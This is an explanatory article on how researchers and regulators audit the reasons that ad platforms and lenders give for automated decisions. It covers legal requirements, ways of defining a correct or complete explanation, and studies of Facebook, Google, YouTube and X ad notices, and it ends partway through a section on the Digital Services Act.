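# Audits of the reasons platforms give for automated decisions

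## What it takes to check a stated reason

Companies use automated systems to choose which advertisements people see, decide whether to lend to them and calculate their credit scores. Many of these companies also give people reasons for the decisions. A social network puts a "Why am I seeing this ad?" button beside an advertisement, a lender sends a letter listing its grounds for refusing credit, and a scoring firm answers written requests for information. Researchers, regulators and courts have audited some of these reasons by comparing them with what the systems did.

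A stated reason is what a company or system gives as the cause of a decision. A driver is a fact or setting that influenced the decision, so changing it could have changed the outcome. To compare the two, an auditor needs independent knowledge of the drivers, called ground truth. Getting it takes most of the effort in an audit, because the company that writes the reason usually also holds the only record of the drivers.

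Three legal duties underlie most of the cases. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online platforms, requires a platform to give each person who sees an ad "meaningful information" about the main parameters that selected them. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of their data and to an account of the logic behind automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU read the latter as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually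 applied". Both the American commentary and the European judgment use the word "actually", so a merely plausible reason does not satisfy either.

### One refusal and six possible notices

Suppose a lender's program refuses a loan when the applicant has both A, an income below $30,000, and B, a missed payment in the past year. The program never reads C, the time the applicant has lived at their address. The lender refuses an applicant with a low income, a missed payment and a recent move. A and B are both drivers of the refusal, since changing either would have led to an approval, but C is not. The lender could word its notice in many ways.

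| Notice | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Income; missed payment" (A, B) | Correct and complete |
| "Income" (A) | Correct, incomplete |
| "Income; missed payment; time at address" (A, B, C) | Complete, incorrect |
| "Time at address" (C) | Incorrect and incomplete |
| "Income; missed payment. Other reasons may include time at address." | Misleading |
| "Your financial circumstances" | Vague |

An explanation is complete if it names every driver it claims to cover, and correct if everything it names was a driver. The notice with "may include" contains no false sentence, since it asserts only a possibility, but it is misleading because most readers would conclude that the move had counted against them. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) applies this category to Facebook's ad explanations, which typically gave one reason and then added,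 "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad".

A letter that lists principal reasons does not claim to cover every factor. According to the CFPB commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, although the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines "principal reason" well. This does not matter in the toy case, because A and B contribute equally and a letter that omits either is incomplete on any reading of the term. With forty factors of unequal weight, an auditor who calls a letter incomplete has to defend a view of which factors were principal, and the lender may disagree.

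Vagueness is a separate fault, because a notice can be correct and complete but still vague. Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026), in *A Year Under the DSA*, sort ad explanations into broad ones, such as "because of your interests", and precise ones, which give both the category and its value, such as an age of 18 to 24 and a location in Germany. "Your financial circumstances" covers A and B without mentioning C, but it would also fit almost any other rule the lender might have used, so no test could show it to be false. American law rules out some vague reasons. The trade association America's Credit Unions, in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, quotes the regulation, which says that citing the lender's "internal standards or policies" or a failure to reach a qualifying score is insufficient. But the commentary still lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that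 the residence was too short.

### Three things that "the reason" can mean

The toy rule is simpler than most systems, where "the reason" could refer to an input the rule used, a factor with a large average influence on the score, or a change that would have reversed the outcome. These three can differ.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) illustrate this with a small calculation in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. Three yes-or-no inputs, X, Y and Z, each equal 1. The system computes the score X + Y + 10XZ + 10YZ, which is 22 here, and acts if the score is at least 1. To divide the score among the inputs, they use Shapley values, a method from game theory that switches the inputs on one at a time, records how much each adds, and averages the results over all six possible orders. Z adds 20 points when it comes last and nothing when it comes first, and its average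 is 10, compared with 6 each for X and Y.

Z is therefore the top reason by average influence. But without Z the score would still be 2, and the system would act the same way. This is true for every combination of the other inputs, because the score has already reached 1 if X or Y is present, and Z adds nothing if both are absent. Z is therefore not a driver, although it is an input of the rule and carries the largest weight.

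A factor's average influence also depends on the method used to calculate it, because methods differ in what they treat as the absence of a factor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, cites a comparison of six of them on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both methods ranked the factors in the same order.

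One could apply Shapley values to the decision instead of the score. That removes Z, but it leaves a gap that matters to anyone who has just been turned down. Compare the toy lender, which refuses when A and B both hold, with a stricter one that refuses when either holds. For an applicant with both problems, A and B each get a weight of one half at both lenders. At the toy lender this applicant needs to fix only one problem. At the stricter lender they need to fix both. In the language of logic, each fact is necessary for the refusal at the toy lender and sufficient for it at the stricter one. (*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also sorts explanations of this type into necessary and sufficient reasons, and finds that nearly all existing methods supply only sufficient ones.)

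Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore explain a decision by a set of inputs that meets two conditions: changing the whole set reverses the decision, and changing only part of it does not. The toy lender's refusal has two such sets, A alone and B alone, while the stricter lender's has one, made up of A and B together. A fact is a driver if it belongs to at least one such set. An auditor who changed only one fact at a time would wrongly conclude that neither the income nor the missed payment made any difference to the stricter lender's decision.

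A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, noted in an early definition that one decision can have many such explanations, and that giving several is often more informative than giving only the closest one. In a credit example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, one refusal has at least three: an above-average loan amount, a below-average income, and a below-average credit score. Moving any one of these to the average would have changed the decision. A company that reports only the income is telling the truth, but it was free to choose which true explanation to give.

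The principal reasons American lenders give for refusing credit need not be counterfactual. Under one method in the CFPB commentary, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for other applicants. Barocas and colleagues observe that this comparison ignores the boundary between approval and refusal. A lender can therefore follow the method correctly and name a factor even though changing it alone would not have led to approval.

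A correct counterfactual explanation of one decision does not guarantee the outcome of the next application. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her application and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000, so she saves for two years. By then she is 34 and perhaps earns more, and an irregular model might refuse her on the new figures. It might even approve a balance of $14,000 and refuse a higher one. The bank's explanation was true of the first decision, but she assumed, as most people would, that it would also hold for a later one.

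### Where ground truth comes from

Auditing software is easy in one respect, because anyone who can run the system can change an input and watch the output, which is seldom possible with causes in nature. But outsiders can rarely run the system, so the audits have relied on four other sources of knowledge, each with its own weakness.

The most direct way to check a stated reason is to choose the inputs. An auditor who buys an ad decides whom it should reach and can then read what the platform discloses about it. Benzaamia and colleagues bought a YouTube campaign, selected only a location (France), which Google requires, and let Google's software optimise delivery. Google's public ad repository then listed demographic information and contextual signals beside the location and attributed all three to the advertiser. The researchers knew they had not selected the other two, but they could not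 tell whether those two had influenced delivery anyway, because Google's software also helps choose the audience and they could not see how it works. This kind of test also depends on the company giving the auditor access. The team wanted to repeat the experiment on X, formerly Twitter, but X did not approve their advertiser account during the study.

An auditor can instead control who receives the decision by using a test account, whose history contains only what the auditor put there. On YouTube, the same team ran identical searches from four fresh profiles with different privacy settings and looked at ads that reached all four. The profile with ad personalisation and search history switched on got "search terms" as a reason. The notices to the other three cited only the time of day and the general location. It looks very much as if those three notices left out a factor that influenced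 the decision, but an auditor who knows everything the account did still has to guess which parts of it the platform used. Platforms may also explain decisions differently to fresh accounts than to accounts that people have used for ten years.

Some companies describe the same decision in two places, and anyone can compare the two disclosures. A user of X might read that an ad was for people interested in data centers, while X's repository listed keywords such as "laptop computers" and "desktop" for the same ad. If both disclosures are presented as covering the targeting, at least one is wrong or incomplete. The comparison cannot show which, and Benzaamia and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies in the notices, the repository or both. Agreement between the two would prove even less, since a company can fill both from the same faulty record.

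Courts and regulators can demand the internal records. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the protected information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. This gets them closer than any other outsider to the factors behind a decision, but the process is slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the scoring firm had not adequately explained the assessment that led to a woman being refused a phone contract of €10 a month. In February 2025 the CJEU was still deciding what an adequate explanation would contain. Such proceedings also cover one case at a time, usually after a complaint, and much of what the judges see may stay confidential.

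An outsider with enough past decisions could train a model that predicts them well and examine which factors it uses, but the original system may never have relied on those factors. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets. It finds that models which make equivalent predictions can still give different explanations, depending mainly on model type.

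### One counterexample, or a rate

How much evidence an audit needs depends on the claim it tests. The claim that a platform's explanations are always complete can be refuted by one notice that leaves out a factor known to have influenced the decision. Andreou and colleagues relied on this when they studied Facebook with 35 volunteers recruited from co-workers and family. The group was not representative of Facebook's users, but that doesn't affect whether a counterexample is valid. The auditor does have to be right that the omitted factor influenced the decision, because the whole refutation rests on a single case.

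Even a thousand complete notices don't guarantee that the next one will be complete. Andreou and colleagues concede that proving explanations always have some property is likely impossible, even with far more users.

To estimate how often explanations fail, an auditor needs a representative sample, in which people and decisions appear about as often as they do in ordinary use. Volunteers who install a browser extension are obviously not representative of all users, but an unrepresentative choice of decisions is easier to overlook. Auditors design test ads to expose faults, so if forty of fifty test ads produce an incomplete notice, that 80% rate is weak evidence of the rate among ads people normally see. Large collections of real notices can also be unrepresentative. Benzaamia and colleagues sampled 3,500 YouTube notices but could link only 189 ads to a repository entry without ambiguity.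 The discrepancy rates they report for Google come from those 189 ads, which may well differ from the ads that outsiders can't trace.

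## Facebook's ad explanations, tested with the researchers' own ads

Facebook began explaining its ads to users in 2014, according to Quartz. A "Why am I seeing this?" button opened a short notice about the audience the advertiser wanted to reach. In February 2018, Andreou and colleagues published a test of these notices. They bought ads, aimed them at volunteers whose notices they could record, and compared each notice with the audience they had selected. Facebook has since changed its notices, so these results apply to the earlier system.

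Most notices had two parts. The first stated a reason as fact, for example that the computer maker Acer wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. The second gave an age range, a gender and a location that the advertiser might also have chosen. About a quarter of the notices lacked the second part. In the researchers' own campaigns, this happened only when they had selected nothing beyond age, gender and location.

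### Three processes behind an ad

Before showing an ad, Facebook has to infer attributes about its users, such as "Motherhood" or "New mover", from what they do on the site and elsewhere, including the pages they like and the websites they visit. In 2018 it also added attributes bought from data brokers, companies that compile personal records from sources such as loyalty cards and voter rolls. The advertiser selects an audience by combining attributes, and sets a bid and a goal for the campaign. Whenever an eligible person is available, Facebook runs an auction among the competing ads to choose one for that person.

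Andreou and colleagues tested what Facebook disclosed about how it infers users' attributes and how advertisers choose their audience. They left the process of matching ads to users for later work, because its outcome depends on every rival bid and every available user as well as on Facebook's own algorithm.

A notice could list all of an advertiser's choices and still omit part of the reason a person saw the ad. As *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) explains, a person sees an ad only if they belong to the advertiser's audience and Facebook's delivery software rates the ad relevant enough to help it win the auction. The software decides more when the audience is larger. If an advertiser asks for all adults in France, its choices explain very little about why one particular adult saw the ad.

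In most cases, the advertiser's choices are still part of why a person sees an ad. If an ad is aimed at people who have both of two attributes, anyone lacking either one would be outside the audience. The researchers noticed a small gap in this reasoning. Facebook's terms allowed it to broaden an advertiser's criteria when it believed this would make the campaign more effective, so a person might have received the ad even without one of the attributes.

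### What counted as a fault

In their conference talk, Andreou and colleagues used the example of an advertiser who wants to reach people interested in both koalas and kangaroos. Here, T is the set of attributes the advertiser selected, S is the set the notice states as fact, and P is the set it introduces with "may". The terms from the loan example then describe how these sets compare.

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
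|---|---|---|
| Correct | Everything in S and P is in T | "Interested in koalas" |
| Incorrect | Something in S is not in T | "Interested in wallabies" |
| Misleading | All of S is in T, but something in P is not | "Interested in koalas; may also want people interested in wallabies" |
| Complete | S and P together cover T | "Interested in koalas and kangaroos" |

When an advertiser targets people who meet any one of several criteria, a complete notice need not list them all. If an ad targets people who like either pizza or both koalas and kangaroos, a notice written for a pizza lover can be complete without mentioning the animals. The study therefore allowed a personalised notice to list only the selected attributes that Facebook held for the reader.

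The study uses "misleading" more narrowly than a reader of the abstract might expect. The term depends only on what the advertiser selected, not on what readers believe or what Facebook intended. Suppose an advertiser uploads a person's email address to target them and also selects an interest in travel, and the notice mentions only the travel interest. Many people would call that notice misleading, but under the study's definition it is merely incomplete.

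### 135 campaigns for 35 people

The researchers wrote a Chrome extension that recorded each ad on a volunteer's Facebook page and requested its explanation. Facebook usually stopped supplying explanations for a while after about ten requests in an hour, so the extension queued its requests. It collected 26,173 different ads and their explanations from 35 users. These showed what ordinary explanations looked like, but the researchers could not see what targeting the advertisers had selected.

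To check Facebook's explanations against targeting they knew, the researchers needed their own ads to reach the same 35 people among Facebook's roughly two billion users. They bid €25 per thousand showings when Facebook suggested €7 to €8, and asked it to reach as many people as possible. They often restricted the audience to the city of about 150,000 inhabitants where most of the volunteers lived. For some campaigns they uploaded lists of contact details, which Facebook matches to accounts. Along with the volunteers, one list included 900 American voters, another 9,350 voters from North Carolina, and a third 10,000 French mobile numbers. The researchers added these strangers because campaigns with an audience below about 20 often failed. The ads were bland suggestions to take a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice, each worded differently so that the researchers could tell the campaigns apart.

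They ran 135 campaigns, of which 96 reached at least one volunteer. These produced 254 explanations, seen by 14 people.

### One attribute at a time

The researchers required two attributes in 51 campaigns and three in another 28. Every recipient had all the required attributes, but each notice named exactly one of them.

Only 14 people saw these notices, but one counterexample would have been enough. The campaigns may have been unusual because they had small audiences and padded lists, but the same pattern appeared in 26,173 ordinary ads. None had a notice with more than one attribute in its first part, and it is hard to believe that no advertiser among them had combined two. Facebook had the information it needed, since, as co-author Alan Mislove told Quartz, the company knows how the advertiser chose to target.

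Andreou and colleagues said in their talk that incomplete explanations "are not inherently bad". A regulator checking for discrimination may need the full list of attributes, but the same list could overwhelm someone who is just curious. Matt Hural, a product manager at Facebook, defended its notices on similar grounds, telling Quartz that people in the company's tests had consistently preferred "a few reasons", which they could use to adjust their settings. *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising* offers some outside support, since its 32 participants preferred explanations that they could interpret and that did not feel creepy.

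These arguments reasonably support short notices. They offer less support for notices with a single attribute, since one is fewer than "a few", and they don't establish which attribute to keep. Andreou and colleagues suggest ranking attributes by rarity or sensitivity. If 90% of users have one attribute and 1% have the other, the reader learns almost nothing from the common one, while the rare one distinguishes them from 99% of users. A platform could also show the most informative reason on the notice and put the full list one click away, which would serve both curious users and regulators.

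The explanations mostly did well on the study's other tests. Different people got different explanations for the same ad with 10,936 of the ads collected. To find out why, the researchers targeted two campaigns at people who had either of two interests, and each recipient's explanation showed the interest that person had. When a campaign reached several volunteers, their explanations matched in 61 of 65 cases, and differences in the recipients' attributes accounted for the other four. Explanations were also fairly stable over time. Of 12,144 ads that the same person saw more than once, 3% came with different explanations on different occasions, and in over half of those, Facebook listed a different location in the second part of the explanation.

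### Which attribute Facebook showed

When a notice has room for only one attribute, the rule for choosing it matters. The researchers first tested whether the order in which the advertiser enters the attributes affects the choice. They ran two pairs of interests in both orders, and the notice for each pair stayed the same.

They then paired attributes of the same type, such as two interests or two behaviours, and checked how many users had each. In 23 such campaigns, all 52 explanations named the more common attribute. If Facebook had picked at random, the probability of this happening in all 23 campaigns would be about one in eight million. Random choice is therefore unlikely, but another rule might have produced the same results, such as a fixed internal ranking in which the popular attributes happen to be near the top. The researchers wrote that their result suggests the popularity rule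 but does not conclusively prove it.

When a campaign combined attributes of different types, their type rather than their popularity determined which one the explanation showed. Demographic attributes, such as being a parent, came first, followed by interests, uploaded lists of contact details, and finally behaviours, which include travel habits and the kind of phone a person uses. The table counts how often each pair of types appeared together in the 61 mixed campaigns. A campaign with three types appears in two rows.

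| Types in the same campaign | Type shown | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Interest and contact list | Interest | 38 |
| Demographic and contact list | Demographic | 10 |
| Demographic and behaviour | Demographic | 7 |
| Demographic and interest | Demographic | 5 |
| Interest and behaviour | Interest | 5 |
| Contact list and behaviour | Contact list | 4 |

There were no exceptions, but while 38 campaigns support ranking interests above contact lists, only four support ranking contact lists above behaviours.

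In one of the study's examples, an advertiser targets people interested in both "Video games", an attribute that 915 million users had, and "Photography", which 659 million had. Both attributes are interests, so type doesn't determine which one the notice mentions. It mentions video games because more users have that interest. The notice doesn't tell recipients that they also had to be interested in photography to be in the audience.

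Hiding an interest in photography does little harm, but advertisers can hide more sensitive interests the same way. Goga (2019), in *Facebook's 'transparency' efforts hide key reasons for showing ads*, reports that an advertiser who typed "alcoholic" into Facebook's targeting tool could get the suggestion "Alcoholics Anonymous". If the advertiser selects that interest and adds "Video games", then under the rule the notice mentions only the interest in video games. Adding it also excludes everyone in the intended group who doesn't care for games. A more popular interest, such as "Facebook" itself, which 1.3 billion users had, would exclude fewer people.

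Goga, a co-author of the 2018 study, describes one such campaign that the team ran. They uploaded the volunteers' email addresses and added "Photography" and "Facebook" as criteria. The notice gave an interest in Facebook as the reason. It left out photography and the advertiser's use of the recipient's email address, which was surely the most specific criterion.

The order of types limits which decoys work. Andreou and colleagues mention the attribute for people who use Facebook on any mobile device, which covered two billion users, so adding it would exclude almost nobody. Because it is a behaviour, and behaviours came last, it could conceal another behaviour but not an interest. Goga also suggests that an advertiser could hide a focus on people with incomes below $20,000 by adding an interest in Facebook. That may be right, but the experiments do not establish it, because income labels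 came from data brokers and the researchers never determined where broker attributes stood in the order.

Facebook responded to the worry about decoys by saying that it reviews every ad before running it and aims to catch malicious advertisers at that stage. This review had already failed at least once. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica bought an ad in Facebook's housing category that excluded African-Americans, Hispanics and Asian-Americans, according to its article *Facebook Doesn't Tell Users Everything It Really Knows About Them*. Facebook then said it would build an automated system to help it spot ads that discriminate illegally.

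The notices did not show exclusions like these. The researchers ran three campaigns that excluded people with a certain interest, behaviour or demographic attribute, and the notices mentioned only the contact list used alongside the exclusion. Three is a small number, but no notice among the 26,173 ordinary ads mentioned an exclusion either. Excluded people never receive the ad, so they cannot open its explanation. If the notices sent to everyone else also omit the exclusion, no user can discover it from an explanation.

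Two papers from 2019 used the rule. *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency* used it to interpret the explanations that ProPublica's readers had collected for political ads. In *Measuring the Facebook Advertising Ecosystem*, Andreou, Silva and colleagues applied it to the ads of 622 people. They found that 3% of ads were targeted through contact lists, but under the rule this figure was probably too low, because a notice that names an interest may conceal a contact list. They could not say how much too low, because they did not know how often advertisers combine types of targeting in one ad. The share of ordinary notices that leave something out is unknown for the same reason. The study did find that 24% of advertisers used several attributes, but an advertiser can do that by running several ads with one attribute each.

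The larger collection also contained a possible error. Around the turn of 2018, many notices from unrelated advertisers began to give the same demographic reason, that the reader was a "Member of a Family-based household". The researchers suspected a bug at Facebook. If they were right, those notices may have been incorrect in the strict sense, a fault they never found in the controlled campaigns. But these were other people's ads, and nobody outside Facebook could confirm the error without knowing what the advertisers had selected.

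Researchers can also recover an advertiser's choices without relying on the notice. Andreou (2019), in *Auditing, Measuring, and Bringing Transparency to Social Media Advertising Ecosystems*, pooled the attributes of all the monitored users who had received an ad and worked out what they had in common. In tests on campaigns whose targeting he knew, the method recovered up to 44% of the targeting formulas exactly. It tended to do better with combinations of attributes that few users share, which are the ones a popularity rule is most likely to hide.

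### A location nobody had chosen

The first part of the notices was incomplete, but in the controlled campaigns it listed only criteria the researchers had selected. The second part was less reliable. In 65 campaigns, the researchers used a contact list and one or two attributes but set no location, yet every notice said that the advertiser may have wanted to reach adults living in or near a particular place. The place was Saarbrücken or Paris for some recipients and a suburb of Athens for at least one.

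The location in the notice always matched where the recipient was at the time. Andreou and colleagues guessed that Facebook filled in the recipient's location whenever the advertiser had not specified one. They did not believe that the company was writing misleading notices on purpose, and their guess makes an oversight plausible, since the blank for the location in a template has to be filled with something. The notices were still misleading by their definition, which does not depend on intent.

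A Facebook spokesperson told Quartz that the company was working to fix the location problem. The spokesperson also defended the word "may", saying that people might see an ad because of Facebook's own algorithm as well as the advertiser's selections. This is true of ads in general, and the study can't rule out that location played some part in the auction. But the notice described whom the advertiser "wants to reach", and this advertiser had expressed no preference about location. If Facebook meant to disclose its own algorithm's influence, it wrongly attributed that influence to the advertiser.

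### The Ad Preferences page

Facebook also had an Ad Preferences page, which listed the attributes it had inferred about a user and gave a reason for each inferred interest. The browser extension saved this page every day. The lists ranged from 4 attributes to 893, with a median of 153, and on average about 11 entries appeared or disappeared each day. The page showed no history, so users could not use it to find out which attributes had been available to advertisers on earlier days.

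Facebook's reasons followed a few templates. In 4,518 of the 9,929 reasons, Facebook told users that they had liked a page related to the interest, and in 4,352 that they had clicked on a related ad. Another 785 only referred to "what you do on Facebook". The researchers counted a reason as precise if it identified the action well enough for someone to reproduce the inference. By this standard, 97% were imprecise. For example, a user who wanted to remove an interest based on a like could not tell which like to withdraw. The exceptions were 249 reasons that named an app the user had installed and 25 that recorded the user's own choice.

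*Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe* (2018) examined 5.5 million ad preferences and found only six explanation templates, five of which match those in the smaller study of 35 people's accounts. The sixth cites comments, posts, shares or reactions related to the interest, without identifying the specific activity.

Vague reasons are also hard to prove wrong. To test whether Facebook's reasons were correct, Andreou and colleagues created an account and used it only to like 22 pages, 7 about American politics and 15 about television shows. Facebook inferred 27 interests and said that each came from the user liking a related page. The researchers found no sign of an error. The test could have exposed a false claim that the user had clicked on an ad, but it could not show whether Facebook had linked each interest to the right page, because Facebook didn't name the page.

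The Ad Preferences page was also incomplete. For 24 users, the extension found a total of 205 attributes that appeared in their ad explanations but never on their pages. The daily copy may have missed some that were on the page for less than a day. But no volunteer's page showed any attributes from data brokers. The researchers confirmed that advertisers could still use those attributes. They tried six, and ads using two of them reached a volunteer with a notice citing a broker.

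ProPublica had reported the same omission in December 2016, after comparing Facebook's list for advertisers with the categories that users could see. Facebook told ProPublica that it left out the brokers' data because the data was widely available and Facebook had not collected it. In IBTimes' *Facebook Privacy*, a spokesperson objected that the ad notices did inform people when they were in a data provider's audience, and linked to the provider's opt-out. The experiments partly support this. In three campaigns with attributes from the broker Acxiom, the notices described the audience as "based on data provided by Acxiom" but did not specify whether the data concerned the reader's income, home or shopping.

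The share of attributes missing from the page depends on the counting method. Andreou and colleagues found that 507 of the 1,121 ready-made attributes offered to American advertisers, or 45%, came from brokers. That count excludes the many interests that advertisers could find by typing in a search term. ProPublica's list had about 29,000 categories, of which nearly 600, or about 2%, came from brokers. Neither figure measures how often advertisers used broker data. In the 2019 follow-up, only 1% of ads had notices that cited broker data, though 45% of the study's users had received at least one such ad.

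The brokers' labels were often more sensitive than Facebook's own, covering details such as net worth and credit cards, so even the lower figure is a serious gap. On 28 March 2018, about five weeks after the researchers presented their study, Facebook confirmed that it was ending Partner Categories, the tool that let advertisers use broker data. Axios' *Facebook shutting down third-party ad targeting tool* (2018) connected the decision to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users.

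## Google, YouTube and X: checking one disclosure against another

Andreou and colleagues could check Facebook's notices because they had bought the ads themselves. Auditors of Google and X have more often compared what a company discloses in one place with what it shows or discloses in another. This lets them cover far more ads than they could afford to buy. But when two disclosures conflict, the auditor can seldom tell which is correct.

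### An empty settings page

Google's Ad Settings page listed the interests and demographic details Google had inferred about a person and let the person edit them. Google later turned it into My Ad Center (*How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, 2023). In 2012, Wills and Tatar compared Ad Settings with the ads Google showed and found that the ads could change while the page stayed the same. Their study was small and mostly manual. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) automated the comparison and added a statistical test.

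The researchers ran 1,000 automated browsers in batches of ten. Half the browsers, picked at random, visited 100 websites about substance abuse while the others waited. All of them then collected Google's ads from the Times of India website. Google's settings page listed no interests for any of the 1,000 browsers. Yet those that had visited the substance abuse websites received ads for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed more than 3,300 times, about 16% of all the ads they received, while the other browsers received none for the centre.

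Ads vary from hour to hour for reasons outsiders can't see, so the researchers had to rule out chance. They trained a classifier on the ads shown to 90% of the browsers, and it assigned 81% of the remaining browsers to the correct group. When they shuffled the group labels within each batch, almost none of the shuffles matched that accuracy (p < 0.00005).

Eight experiments followed this design. The four on substance abuse and the one on disability found a significant effect on the ads, while those on mental disorders, infertility and adult websites did not. In the disability experiment the settings page did change, though not as the researchers had expected. The method can establish an effect but cannot rule one out, so the three null results do not show that the page was complete.

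The empty page does not prove that Google hid an inference, either. The rehabilitation centre's website was among the 100 that the browsers visited, and advertisers can pay to reach people who have already visited their site, a practice called remarketing. If the centre did this, a visit to its website triggered the ads, and Google may never have inferred an interest in substance abuse. A page described as listing only inferred interests could omit the visit and still be complete. But Google described the page more broadly, as a tool that "helps you control the ads you see", and a user who found it empty would reasonably conclude that their browsing had no effect on their ads.

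Entries that did appear on the page could be real drivers. In another experiment, all the browsers visited a dating website and half of them then deleted the dating interest from the page. Dating ads were prominent only for the browsers that had kept it. The gender setting mattered too. When Datta and colleagues sent browsers to job websites, those set to male received ads for a coaching service for "$200k+" jobs 1,852 times and those set to female 318 times. (Two months later these ads had almost disappeared, and a repeat was inconclusive.)

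### What Twitter's notices left out

*What Twitter Knows* (Wei, Stamos and colleagues, 2020) used a fuller record for comparison. Twitter let users download a file listing the ads they had seen in the previous 90 days and the criteria advertisers had used to reach them. The team collected these files from 231 users in the United States and Britain, covering 240,651 ads and 30 types of targeting.

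Twitter's notices usually mentioned only two types of targeting criteria, interests and location, and mostly gave the location as a country. In the files, 72% of the ads also had an age criterion. Interests appeared 25,284 times, far less often than lists of people that advertisers had uploaded (113,952) or "follower lookalikes", people who resemble a particular account's followers (242,709). One ad can use several criteria of the same type, so these counts don't give the share of ads that used each type, but the notices clearly did not focus on the types advertisers used most.

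Some of the uploaded lists were sensitive, with names such as "Christian Audience to Exclude" and "LGBT Suppression List". A notice that cited an interest and a country would have revealed nothing about them. The study gives no rate of incomplete notices because the team worked from the usual form of Twitter's notices and did not match each ad to its own notice.

The files were themselves a company disclosure, and they were unclear at first. Each ad had a field of "matched" criteria, some of which seemed mutually exclusive, such as two separate income brackets. The researchers couldn't tell whether the field listed only the criteria the user had met or everything the advertiser had selected. They asked Twitter repeatedly, once through a GDPR request from a team member who was an EU citizen. After more than four and a half months, Twitter confirmed that the user had met every criterion in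 the field.

The study is also relevant to Facebook's defence that people prefer a few reasons. Participants rated several explanations of ads from their own files. About 49% found the explanation modelled on Twitter's to be useful, compared with 71% for a version that showed which of many targeting types applied and 79% for the most detailed version, which added facts such as the user's device and IP address. But the most detailed version also made 77% of participants more concerned about their privacy, compared with 35% for the one modelled on Twitter's. Wei and colleagues suggest that this gives platforms a conflict of interest, which may explain why they disclose so little.

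### One ad with two explanations

YouTube advertisers can choose the exact videos on which an ad will appear, an option called placement. Medjkoune, Goga and Senechal (2023) used it for a controlled test in *Marketing to Children Through Online Targeted Advertising*. They bought one campaign and placed it on 29 videos. Nine were for a general audience, 15 were children's videos that linked to YouTube Kids, and five were children's videos without the link. The researchers then watched the videos from a single browser profile and collected the notices.

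On the 14 videos without a link to YouTube Kids, the notice correctly gave "The video you are watching" as a reason, and also listed the viewer's activity and location. On the videos with the link, Google told the same viewer that the ad was not personalised and that its distribution depended on "other factors (such as the time or your geographical position)".

This is stronger evidence than a mismatch between two disclosures, because the researchers had chosen the placement themselves and knew how the ad was targeted. They concede that the second notice is "not necessarily wrong". Choosing a video involves no personal data, and it could count as one of the "other factors". But the notice is incomplete because it omits the criterion the advertiser had chosen, and it is probably misleading because its two examples lead the reader to think of something else.

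In four other campaigns, the team combined placement on children's videos with interests such as sport or food, and Google's delivery statistics indicated that only people with those interests had received the ads. If Google attached its standard notice for linked videos to any of these ads, it falsely claimed that the ad was not personalised. After the US Federal Trade Commission fined it $170 million in 2019, YouTube promised to stop personalised ads on children's videos.

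Medjkoune and colleagues also used the notices to estimate how often real advertisers place ads on children's videos. They first checked that "The video you are watching" appeared for their own placed ads, and that it did not appear in four campaigns with other kinds of targeting. They found it on 7% of the ads they collected from children's videos. They call this an upper bound, because some kind of targeting they had not tested might produce the same wording. But they had also found in their placement test that the "not personalised" notice can conceal a placement. That notice came with 1,803 of the 2,714 ads they collected, so the true share may be well above 7%.

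### What Articles 26 and 39 require

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, made both the notice and the public record compulsory. Under Article 26, users must be able to reach the notice directly from the ad, and it must identify the main parameters in a "clear, concise and unambiguous manner and in real time". A recital, one of the explanatory passages that accompany the law, adds that the notice should cover the method used (such as contextual advertising), the main profiling criteria, and any means users have of changing them.

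Article 39 requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to maintain an ad repository. They must keep each ad on record for at least a year after it stops running. If the advertiser aimed the ad at particular groups, the entry must give the main targeting parameters, including any used to exclude people. This fills the gap Facebook's notices left about exclusions. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that the information is "accurate and complete". According to another recital, the repository should include delivery criteria as well as targeting criteria, so it should record what the platform's software did with the advertiser's instructions.

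Both articles refer to "main" parameters, so a platform that leaves out a minor factor has not necessarily broken the law. Somebody has to decide which factors were the main ones, as with the principal reasons for a credit denial.

### Precise wording on four platforms

Benzaamia and colleagues measured Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X against both articles, using 48,511 notices from volunteers in Germany who had installed Who Targets Me, a browser extension that records ads and their explanations. Facebook accounts for 38,011 of the notices, which go back to 2017. To compare the platforms, the researchers drew 3,500 notices from each, all from September 2024 to March 2025.

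They split the notices into separate reasons and classed each reason as precise if it gave a value as well as a category, or broad if it did not.

| Platform | Precise | Names the source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 99.6% | 72% |
| Facebook | 98.6% | 84% |
| X | 76.8% | about 15% |
| YouTube | 1.1% | about 15% |

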